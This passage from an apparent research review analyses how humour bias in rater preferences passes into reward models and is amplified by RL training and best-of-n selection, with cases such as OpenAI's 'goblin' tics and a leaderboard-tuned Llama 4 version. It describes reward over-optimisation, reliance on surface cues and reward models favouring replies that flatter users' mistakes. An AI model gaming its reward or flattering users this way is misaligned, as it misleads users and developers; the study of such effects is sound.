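Both analyses find correlations, so the preference for funnier texts may be partly a preference for something that accompanies humour.

Some of the users had asked for humour. People use Arena to request stories, poems and jokes as well as advice, and the funnier response to a creative request is often the better one. Movva and colleagues report that 18% of Arena pairs differ in whether a response directly provides the creative content the user requested, so such requests are common. These are probably the pairs that differ most often in humour. The 69% includes both votes for humour that users requested and any votes for jokes that got in the way of an answer.

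Neither method separates the two cases. The autoencoder of Movva and colleagues uses the two texts without the prompt, because adding the prompt barely improved its predictions on average. The humour judge that Findeis and colleagues used picks the funnier text but doesn't have to assess whether the prompt called for humour. They labelled the topic of every Arena conversation, so someone could repeat the comparison without creative writing. If voters still chose the funnier text about as often when the prompts asked for practical help, humour bias would be a more convincing explanation.

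Refusals may also account for some of the preference for the funnier text, because they are seldom funny and Arena voters dislike them so much that they chose the refusing text only about one time in eight. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the pairs that differ in humour consist of a joke and a refusal. The joke would win about 88% of those, and the funnier text would need to win only 64% of the rest to reach 69% overall. Refusals would then explain part of the preference, but most of it would remain.

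Humorous text also tends to be informal. One description that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets combines jokes, exclamations and emojis, so its effect can't be assigned to any one of them. Findeis and colleagues tested casual language separately. Arena voters chose the more casual text 60% of the time and the funnier one 69% of the time, so informality alone probably doesn't explain their preference for humour. PRISM raters chose the more casual text only 35% of the time, so they may have marked jokes down for their casual tone.

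Offensive humour could make the effect of humour on preference positive in one dataset and negative in another. When one text was more offensive than the other, Arena voters chose it 87% of the time, while MultiPref's raters chose it 15% of the time. An offensive joke would therefore tend to win on Arena and lose on MultiPref, even if both groups found it equally funny.

Counterfactual pairs, such as the same tablecloth instructions with and without the joke, would remove these complications because the two texts differ in only one feature. The two groups analysed datasets of texts that people or models wrote separately, so almost nothing is held constant between them. These datasets can show at most whether labels favour or disfavour texts with jokes, and other features of those texts may contribute to the difference.

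Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause raters' choices. For example, if funny responses win on Arena because the other model refused to answer, a reward model trained on those votes may still learn to score humour higher.

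## How the reward model learns the bias

A reward model is trained only to predict raters' choices, so if raters favour jokes, a model that gives jokes higher scores will predict better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the annotator uses to judge the texts in the data. The Bradley–Terry model can be used to calculate how much of a humour bias reaches the score.

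### From biased choices to a biased score

Let q be a text's quality and h its humour, and suppose that raters choose between two texts A and B as follows:

P(A chosen) = σ(Δq + b·Δh).

Here Δq is A's quality minus B's, Δh is A's humour minus B's, and b is the strength of the humour bias. Quality already includes whatever humour is worth for the prompt, so b measures only the extra weight raters give it. b is 0 for unbiased raters and negative for raters who mark jokes down unfairly.

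Now write p for the share of raters who choose A, and d for the reward model's score difference, r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p. If the model predicts A less often than raters choose it, the slope is negative and training raises d. If the model predicts A too often, training lowers d. The loss is smallest where σ(d) equals p, which means that d = Δq + b·Δh. The scores that satisfy this for every pair are

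r = q + b·h,

plus any constant for each prompt. The bias enters the score at full strength. This result assumes unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to fit them, and real training only approximates it. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased labeller in the same way, by adding a weighted bias to the true reward.

Suppose the plain reply about the tablecloth is better than the witty one by 0.5, the witty reply has a humour of 1 and the plain one 0, and b is 0.8. With that b, raters would choose the funnier of two equally good texts 69% of the time, as Arena voters did. This value probably overestimates the bias, since some of those voters had asked for something funny. Unbiased raters would choose the witty reply with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. The biased raters choose it with probability σ(−0.5 + 0.8), or 57%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.3 higher than the plain one.

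Training would push even a correct reward model towards this mistake, because a model that scored the plain reply 0.5 higher would have an average loss of 0.76 on this pair, compared with 0.68 for the biased model. The biased model would also look better when tested on fresh labels from the same raters, agreeing with 57% of them compared with 43% for the correct model.

Collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong reply. After 100 votes on the tablecloth pair, the estimated lead of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the plain reply could still be ahead. After 10,000 votes, the standard error is about 0.02, so the data firmly support the witty reply.

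A bias can also come from a minority of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate an example for raters working under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of text, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted score difference rises from 0 to 0.12. The numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation applies if a fifth of the raters favour jokes.

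### Bias compared with random errors

Now suppose that raters have no humour bias, but a random 20% of their labels are reversed. Without these errors, the plain reply would have received 62% of the votes and the witty reply 38%. Reversing a fifth of each raises the witty reply's share to 43%.

| Labels | Witty reply chosen | Fitted lead of the plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, no random errors | 38% | 0.50 |
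| 20% reversed at random | 43% | 0.30 |
| Humour bias of 0.8 | 57% | −0.30 |
| Humour bias of 0.8 and 20% reversed | 54% | −0.18 |

If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the vote's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so the order of the two texts changes only if more than half the labels are wrong. A humour bias changes the order as soon as b·Δh exceeds the plain reply's lead in quality, and adding random errors does not restore the right order.

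Large amounts of random noise are tolerable if there are enough labels. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found without noise persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The proposed explanation is that the noise needs more samples to average out.

Adding raters does not reduce a bias they share. In another illustration, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the size of the bias harder to estimate but does not change the average shift. Raters who share a language, an age group and a sense of humour may resemble such groups, although the real correlation is unknown.

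### How a reward model can exceed its raters' bias

So far we have assumed that the reward model had access to the true quality of every text. In practice it has to estimate quality, which is often harder than detecting a joke. To score the tablecloth replies correctly, the model has to detect that one of them leaves out the blotting and that this matters, whereas the joke appears in the first sentence.

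Suppose the model detects humour exactly but estimates differences in quality with some random error. The reliability λ is the share of the variation in those estimates that comes from real differences in quality. With a λ of 0.5, half of the variation is error. A model that has to predict choices from such estimates does best if it discounts them, because a large estimated difference is partly luck. The best linear prediction multiplies the estimate by λ:

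fitted score difference ≈ λ · (estimated Δq) + b · Δh.

The model does not shrink the weight it gives humour, so that weight relative to quality rises from b to b/λ, which doubles it when the reliability λ is 0.5. The plain reply's lead of 0.5 in quality then counts for 0.25 on average, while the joke still counts for 0.8. The witty reply therefore leads by 0.55, and the model predicts that raters will choose it about 63% of the time instead of 57%.

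This is an approximation, because the logistic function is nonlinear and the unexplained variation in quality also lowers both weights somewhat. It also assumes that quality and humour are independent across the pairs. The model's predictions can still match the raters' choices on average over the dataset. Its excess bias appears in pairs where a rater can see a difference in quality that the model largely misses.

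A strong language model may contain more information about wine stains than most raters have, but training teaches the reward model to use that information only where it helps predict raters' choices. If raters seldom notice missing steps, training does little to lower the scores of answers that omit them, even if the underlying language model could have explained why blotting matters.

The bias gets worse if the funnier texts in the data also tend to be better, because humour is then useful evidence about the part of quality that the model can't estimate. This can give the reward model a humour bias even if its raters have none. For example, suppose the raters are unbiased, the model's estimate of quality has a reliability of 0.5, and differences in quality and humour have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The best linear prediction of quality then gives estimated quality a weight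 of 0.43 and humour a weight of 0.29.

If raters in the same data give humour 0.8 times the weight of quality (b = 0.8), the model gives it about 2.5 times the weight, compared with 1.6 times if humour and quality are independent. If funny texts tend to be worse, the model's weight on humour falls instead, and it may mark down a harmless joke. None of these changes occur in a model that estimates quality perfectly, because humour then adds no information about quality.

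Refusals in Arena are unfunny and unpopular, which may create a correlation between humour and rater preference. A reward model that recognises refusals poorly could learn to favour humour instead of penalising refusals. This would work well on the training pairs but fail when both replies answer the question.

### Learning the signs of a joke

Under the reliability argument, humour gets its full weight only if the model estimates it accurately. If the model estimates humour with reliability λₕ, the weight of real funniness relative to quality becomes about bλₕ/λ. This matches the raters' relative weight when the model estimates humour and quality equally reliably, and is smaller when it estimates humour less reliably. Several studies suggest that models judge humour poorly, although they are fairly good at detecting that a text is meant to be funny.

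Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, used Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a set topic with a punchline. For each of 200 topics, they prepared eight responses, including popular and unpopular human jokes, jokes written by models, a deliberately serious response and a popular joke from an unrelated topic. Four Japanese speakers rated each response from 0 to 4, and so did GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' ratings of funniness correlated with the human ratings at only 0.17 to 0.27. The table shows some of the average ratings.

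| Response | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular human joke | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Least popular human joke | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Joke from an unrelated topic | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Serious response | 0.98 | 1.40 |

GPT-4.1 distinguished jokes from serious responses but barely distinguished good jokes from bad ones. It rated punchlines unrelated to the topic almost as highly as the best ones. Gemini went further, giving the unrelated punchlines 3.29. Sakabe and colleagues found that people's funniness ratings correlated most closely with how relatable a joke was, while the models' ratings correlated most closely with how novel it was.

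In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which the player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 rounds that people had played online. They picked the same card as the person in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random picking and 19% for always picking the card that is most popular overall. Each round had only one human player, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, and the highest achievable match rate may be low.

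The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than they agreed with people, partly because they tended to pick the same topics. Bodily humour made up 31% to 40% of the picks of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21% of the human picks. The models also picked cards in certain positions in the list more often. A simple statistical model that used only topic and position, and not the sentence the card had to complete, predicted Grok 4's pick in 36% of rounds and GPT-5.2's in 17%.

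Both studies used general-purpose models as judges. A reward model is trained on human choices, so it could learn what its raters find funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained such a model for a joke-writing competition. A language model first compared two jokes on 17 traits, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and a regression then estimated how much each trait mattered to the people who had chosen between the jokes. The trained model's accuracy was 83% on jokes from Reddit, 77% on jokes from a voting site called Humor Arena and 64% on a set labelled by paid raters. A language model prompted only to pick the better joke matched the human choice just 32% to 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

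So a model can learn a particular audience's taste, but that taste may not transfer. The version trained on Reddit was right only 52% of the time on the paid raters' choices and 51% on Humor Arena's, where guessing gives 50%. The version trained on Humor Arena did better, at 61% on both other sets. Every pair in all three sets consisted of two jokes, whereas general preference data contain few pairs that differ in humour. Many of those few presumably compare a joke with no joke, and a reward model learns little from them about which jokes are good.

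Under these conditions the reward model may learn surface markers such as slang, exclamation marks or the form of a one-liner. Suppose b is 0.8 and slangy texts are, on average, 0.5 funnier than the texts they compete with. A model that detects slang but not humour will then give slang a bonus of about 0.4. It will give this bonus to slangy replies even when they contain no joke, but not to dry jokes in formal English.

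Such markers can be crude. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on an online forum, describes a search for the features that moved the scores of a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised the score, and web addresses lowered it. A reader of the post then found 940 pairs in the training data where only the rejected text contained "https://", and 199 where only the chosen text did. Penalising every web address is a bad way to judge answers, but it predicts the label correctly in 83% of those pairs.

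The search also found that a "yo mama" joke scored higher than "I don't know", the answer the author wanted. This is weak evidence that the model rewards humour, because it had learned to penalise the words "I don't know", and an unrelated fact about Paris scored higher too. The model was an early one with seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might rely less on single phrases. Even so, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the same problem in newer preference data, where a reward model relies on surface cues because they do predict the chosen text.

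### What happened with formatting, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how far reward models can depart from human judgement on five features other than humour: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that both texts in the pair had been through the same kind of rewriting and should differ mainly in that feature.

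Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models. They calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated text higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A skew of 80% is not a fault in itself if people also choose the exaggerated text 80% of the time.

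Averaged over the features, miscalibration was 39.4%. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more than people did, and only about 15% for lists, which people also favoured. The average can look worse than it is because a majority of three people is an uncertain measure of what most people prefer. If 60% of people would prefer one text, three random people will produce a majority for the other about 35% of the time, so even a perfect model would seem miscalibrated in about 35% of such pairs. The correlations are more informative because they show the direction of the disagreement. Having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with the reward model's.

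All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset, so the researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one text in a pair used jargon, that text was labelled as the better one 54.4% of the time. Although this bias is slight, the models trained on the data developed a strong bias towards jargon. Something like this would follow from the reliability argument if jargon is easier to detect than expertise. But different people labelled the training pairs and the test pairs, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of raters.

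Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every text with lists or bold type from a set of about 70,000 preference pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the two texts differed only in that formatting and the label always favoured the formatted one. They trained reward models on this modified set and tested each on 200 further pairs that differed only in formatting.

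| Share of biased pairs added | Lists win | Bold type wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition, no more than about 100 pairs, raised the win rate of lists from about 50% to more than 70%. A win means the formatted text scored higher by any margin, so a tiny bonus for lists could produce these percentages when nothing else differs. They do not show that the model would prefer a list to a much better paragraph.

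Humour differs in about 5% of Arena pairs, a far larger share than Zhang and colleagues needed to bias a reward model towards certain formatting. But their added pairs differed only in that formatting and always favoured it, which made the preference unusually easy to learn. Arena's funnier texts win only 69% of the time and differ from their rivals in many other ways. The experiment makes it plausible that a rare feature can shape a reward model, but doesn't show how strongly humour does so.

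Emojis and exclamation marks, two of the features that Zhang and colleagues measured in existing data, often accompany jokes. In a collection of 700,000 preference pairs from several sources, emojis appeared in 0.49% of the chosen texts and 0.61% of the rejected ones, and exclamation marks in 15.4% and 15.9%. A reward model trained on this collection scored the text with emojis higher in only 15% of test pairs, and the text with exclamation marks higher in 28.5%. The labels were only slightly biased against these features, but the model's scores were strongly biased against them, so a reward model could also learn to penalise the outward signs of humour.

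### Mixing datasets with opposite tastes

The formula r = q + b·h has only one b, so it cannot represent two groups of raters who treat jokes differently. Suppose half the labels come from raters with a b of 0.8 and half from raters with a b of −0.8. When two texts are equally good, the first group chooses the funnier one 69% of the time and the second group 31%. Their combined choices split evenly, so the fitted b is zero. If three quarters of the labels come from the first group, the funnier text wins 59% of the time and the fitted b is about 0.38, which is too small for the first group and has the wrong sign for the second.

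Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context. The labels depended on something the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater was or which instructions applied. In HH-RLHF, one of their examples, one set of raters compared texts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A joke might rightly lose under one instruction and win under the other.

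The context is hidden from a reward model only if the texts do not reveal it, and those texts include the prompt. If raters prefer jokes after casual prompts from Arena and reject them after questions about abortion from PRISM, the model can learn to score jokes higher in one kind of conversation and lower in the other. This difference may be appropriate, or it may be a biased response to prompts that merely resemble one dataset. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that the bias towards flattery depends on the view the prompt expresses, so data that include both sides of a debate do not cancel it.

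When people disagree about the same prompt, a reward model can score one reply highest even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no limits on the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks texts by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a text to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. Suppose there is a third reply about the tablecloth that only recommends a stain remover. 60% of raters rank the witty reply first, the plain one second and the stain remover last. The other 40% dislike the joke and rank the plain reply first, the stain remover second and the witty reply last. The plain reply's Borda count is then 70% and the witty reply's is 60%, so the model scores the plain reply higher although most raters prefer the witty one.

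The witty reply gets 60% of the votes against each alternative, so its Borda count is 0.6. The plain reply gets 40% against the witty one and 100% against the stain remover, so its Borda count is 0.7. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the reward model scores the plain reply about 0.3 higher than the witty one. It predicts that 42% of raters will choose the witty reply over the plain one, although 60% do.

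Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* as a preference for broad acceptability, which can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Jokes are likely to divide people in this way, so a reward model trained on a divided population may score them lower than most of its raters would. In this example, that happens to rank the more useful reply first. If the witty reply were equally complete, the same rule would only remove the humour.

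If the witty reply gets 57% of the votes, every rater may slightly prefer it, or 57% may love the joke while 43% hate it. Pairwise labels alone cannot distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that such labels do not identify the different types of rater behind them, and that finding the types requires rankings of at least three texts.

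## How training on the reward enlarges the bias

A biased reward model affects users only when developers train a policy to score well on it or use it to select replies. If 10% of a model's replies to practical questions contain a joke before training, the share afterwards depends on how much higher the reward model scores replies with jokes and on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### From a small bonus to a frequent habit

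For any one prompt, the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref is the starting model, as before, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result into the training objective. The objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

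The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. If jokes score d higher than other replies, the odds of a joke grow by a factor of exp(d/β). In the tablecloth example, the joke lowers quality by 0.5 but the bias adds 0.8 to its score, so d is 0.3. With β at 0.2, the odds grow 4.5 times, from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 2, and the share of replies with a joke rises from 10% to 33%. Without the bias, d would be −0.5, and jokes would almost disappear. If the bias is present and the joke doesn't lower quality, d is 0.8 and the share rises to 86%.

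The table shows the share of replies with a joke after training, starting from 10%.

| Joke's lead in reward | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.06 | 13% | 17% | 27% |
| 0.12 | 17% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 3-point effect that Movva and colleagues found for jokes on Reddit corresponds to a lead of about 0.06, or at most 0.12 if all 3 points are above an even split. Both are slight preferences, but with β at 0.05, a lead of 0.12 puts a joke in more than half of the replies.

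Training with a β below 1 makes the policy more one-sided than the raters were. Suppose a policy can write only the plain tablecloth reply or the witty one, and starts out equally likely to write either. Raters choose the witty reply 57% of the time. With β at 1, the trained policy also writes it 57% of the time, because the formula then matches the Bradley–Terry model. The policy writes the witty reply 82% of the time with β at 0.2, and 95% of the time with β at 0.1.

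The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Real training only approximates the optimal policy, so the percentages in the table indicate the direction in which training pushes a model, and a particular model's percentages may differ.

### When jokes become more common and when they don't

So far all jokes have had the same score. Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition that allows scores to vary. Their proof covers any feature of a text, not only flattery. Let m be the average of exp(r/β) over a group of the starting model's replies. Then

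odds of a joke after training = odds before × m(jokes) / m(other replies).

Jokes become more common if m is larger for jokes than for other replies, and less common if it is smaller. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, the condition depends on average scores alone:

change in share ≈ p · (1 − p) · (average score of jokes − average score of other replies) / β,

where p is the share of jokes at the start.

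Even with very light training, a majority of votes for jokes doesn't guarantee that jokes will become more common. Suppose jokes win 60% of the votes against plain replies in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the joke is offensive and wins only 1%. Jokes win 54% of all votes. But in log-odds, each of the nine comparisons adds 0.41 to the jokes' total and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so jokes score slightly lower on average than plain replies, and the training makes them rarer.

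With a smaller β, the share of jokes after training depends more on the highest-scoring jokes and less on the average joke. Suppose that replies without a joke all score 0, nine jokes in ten score −0.5, and the tenth scores 1, so jokes score 0.35 lower on average. With β at 1, the share of replies with jokes falls from 10% to 8%, but with β at 0.2 it rises to 62%, and nearly all the remaining jokes are of the high-scoring kind. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect jokes to become less common. The increase is harmless unless humour bias has inflated those jokes' scores.

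The effect also depends on how often the starting model jokes. If only one reply in a thousand contains a joke, a lead of 0.3 with β at 0.2 raises the share to less than half a per cent. Under this formula, a model that never jokes after a question about a biopsy will not start, however large the lead. The bias can raise the share most where the starting model jokes in some replies and not in others.

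### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If each reply has a 10% chance of containing a joke, the chance that at least one of 16 replies contains a joke is 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the bonus for humour outweighs every other difference between the replies, the user sees a joke 81% of the time, compared with 34% for 4 replies and 99.9% for 64.

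These figures are upper limits, because replies usually differ in other ways that affect their scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and jokes score 0.3 higher on average, the highest-scoring of 16 replies is a joke only about 16% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling picks the reply with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If a share U of the model's replies score no higher than a given reply, selection multiplies that reply's probability by n · Uⁿ⁻¹. With 16 samples, a reply at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely to appear, while a reply at the median almost never appears. If several replies are otherwise tied, a humour bonus of 0.01 decides the choice as surely as one of 0.8. Humour bias could therefore have a large effect on easy questions, where most replies are about equally good.

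Shapira and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to test their theory on flattery. They took factual questions in which the user also expressed a mistaken belief or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

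The researchers then sampled new replies from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, the chosen reply endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The model also endorsed mistakes more often overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This evidence is about flattery, but the same test would work with joking and plain replies. The result suggests that one reward model could make jokes more common after some prompts and rarer after others, so humour bias could be present even if the overall rate of jokes stayed the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect training to amplify the preferences of raters under stress in the same way.

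### Rising scores and falling quality

A biased reward model can still improve a policy at first. Suppose a model can answer the tablecloth question in three ways: a careless reply of quality 0, the complete plain reply of quality 1, and the witty reply of quality 0.5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but adds 0.8 to the witty reply, for a total of 1.3. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as β falls.

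| β | Careless | Plain | Witty | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 34% | 46% | 21% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 47% | 52% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 1.26 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1.30 | 0.50 |

At first the policy stops producing careless replies, which the reward model rightly scores low, and average quality doubles. Once those replies are gone, the policy can increase its reward only by replacing plain replies with witty ones, and quality falls. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only the reward would miss the drop in quality.

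Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported it for summaries in 2020, and Gao and colleagues studied it in 2022. Shapira and colleagues list it among the complications that could change the results of their analysis, which assumes unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful style gave several of the company's models a comic mannerism. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include them in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody found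 this especially alarming at the time.

The creatures appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's responses, and OpenAI investigated where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, instructed the model to use language playfully and avoid taking weighty subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

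The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had added to it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI does not report how much higher, but under the formula for the optimal policy, even a small difference in score can make the model use the words habitually.

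OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The formula above does not account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely elsewhere.

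OpenAI describes a second route, in which developers reuse texts a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate the examples. If those texts contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins too, and its own texts may become examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant to the conversation.

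OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. This fits the explanation about reused texts, though OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of those texts from the direct effect of the reward.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered texts with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction for that model in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for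 users who want the goblins back.

OpenAI meant this reward to favour playfulness. It does not blame human raters for the result or explain how it built the reward. The case therefore shows what can happen once a reward favours playful text, but it is not evidence that raters have a humour bias. The developers wanted a playful style throughout a reply, but part of what the model learned was to use a few words that often go with that style. It then used those words in conversations where nobody had asked for them.

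### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

A case from a year earlier involves human votes more directly. Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025. The announcement, which the programmer Willison quotes in *llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" rather than the released model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version came second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

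In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, which runs Arena, described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and changed its rules, which had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena ranked the released model well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

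Findeis and colleagues used the published comparisons to measure how the two versions differed. They gave the released model the same prompts and had the same judge as before compare its replies with the Arena version's on the same 40 traits. The table shows the results beside Arena voters' preferences in the team's data from summer 2024, counting only pairs of replies in which the judge found a difference. Both columns are calculated from the reported κ and strength values.

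| Trait | Voters chose the text with more of it | Arena version had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 58% | at least 97% of pairs |
| Bold and italic type | 56.5% | at least 96% |
| Enthusiastic tone | 58.5% | at least 95% |
| Engagement with the user | 51% | at least 95% |
| Personal pronouns | 48.5% | at least 94% |

The first three rows look like amplification. Voters only mildly preferred long, heavily formatted and enthusiastic texts, but the Arena version was longer, bolder and more enthusiastic than the released one almost every time. The last two rows fit less well, because voters were nearly indifferent to engagement and slightly disliked personal pronouns, yet the Arena version had far more of both. These traits may have been part of a chatty style that voters liked for other reasons, or Meta may have chosen the style directly. The comparison isn't enough to determine which,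 because it doesn't show how Meta customised the model.

Arena voters chose the funnier text in about 69% of pairs that differed in humour, a stronger preference than for anything in the table, so a model tuned to win their votes might be expected to joke more. Humour was tested, but it was not among the five traits that the Arena version showed most or the five it showed least, so its strength must lie between −0.03 and 0.94. The Arena version was therefore not noticeably less humorous than the released one, but this range doesn't show whether it was funnier.

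The experimental version of Llama 4 used more of the surface markers that often accompany jokes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports frequent emoticons in its published replies, and Digital Watch reports that users missed the expressive, emoji-filled style when they tried the released model.

### Training a model to be funny

Even if training on a biased reward produces more jokes, training on a reward for funniness may not produce better ones. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, tested this mainly on captions for New Yorker cartoons and found no improvement.

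Lange trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on people's ratings of captions. On new cartoons, about 65% of the time, this humour judge picked the caption that people had rated higher. He then fine-tuned a small language model on good human captions and trained it further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several texts for the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Some versions trained on the humour judge alone, and others added a second reward for captions that were surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

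The judge's average humour score for the model's captions was 0.85 both before and after GRPO, compared with 0.81 for human captions. People in a survey disagreed that the model's captions were funnier. The 46 participants each ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, making 920 rankings. One caption came from the fine-tuned model, one from a model after GRPO with both rewards, and one from the top tenth of human entries.

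| Caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| The same model after GRPO | 14.7% | 45.4% |

In a direct comparison of the two machine captions, the fine-tuned model's won 51.8% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey did not test the version trained on the humour reward alone, but that version had not improved on the judge's own scores either.

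Lange changed one part of the training at a time to find out why the humour score was not rising. With a simple reward for captions above a minimum length, the model improved quickly, so the algorithm worked. Removing the KL penalty or using larger groups of captions made almost no difference. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, increased the humour score. At 100 times the original rate, the score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the model wrote the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons. Across the different rewards, the repeated captions included "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle", a string of repetitions of "myth", and the word "sorry".

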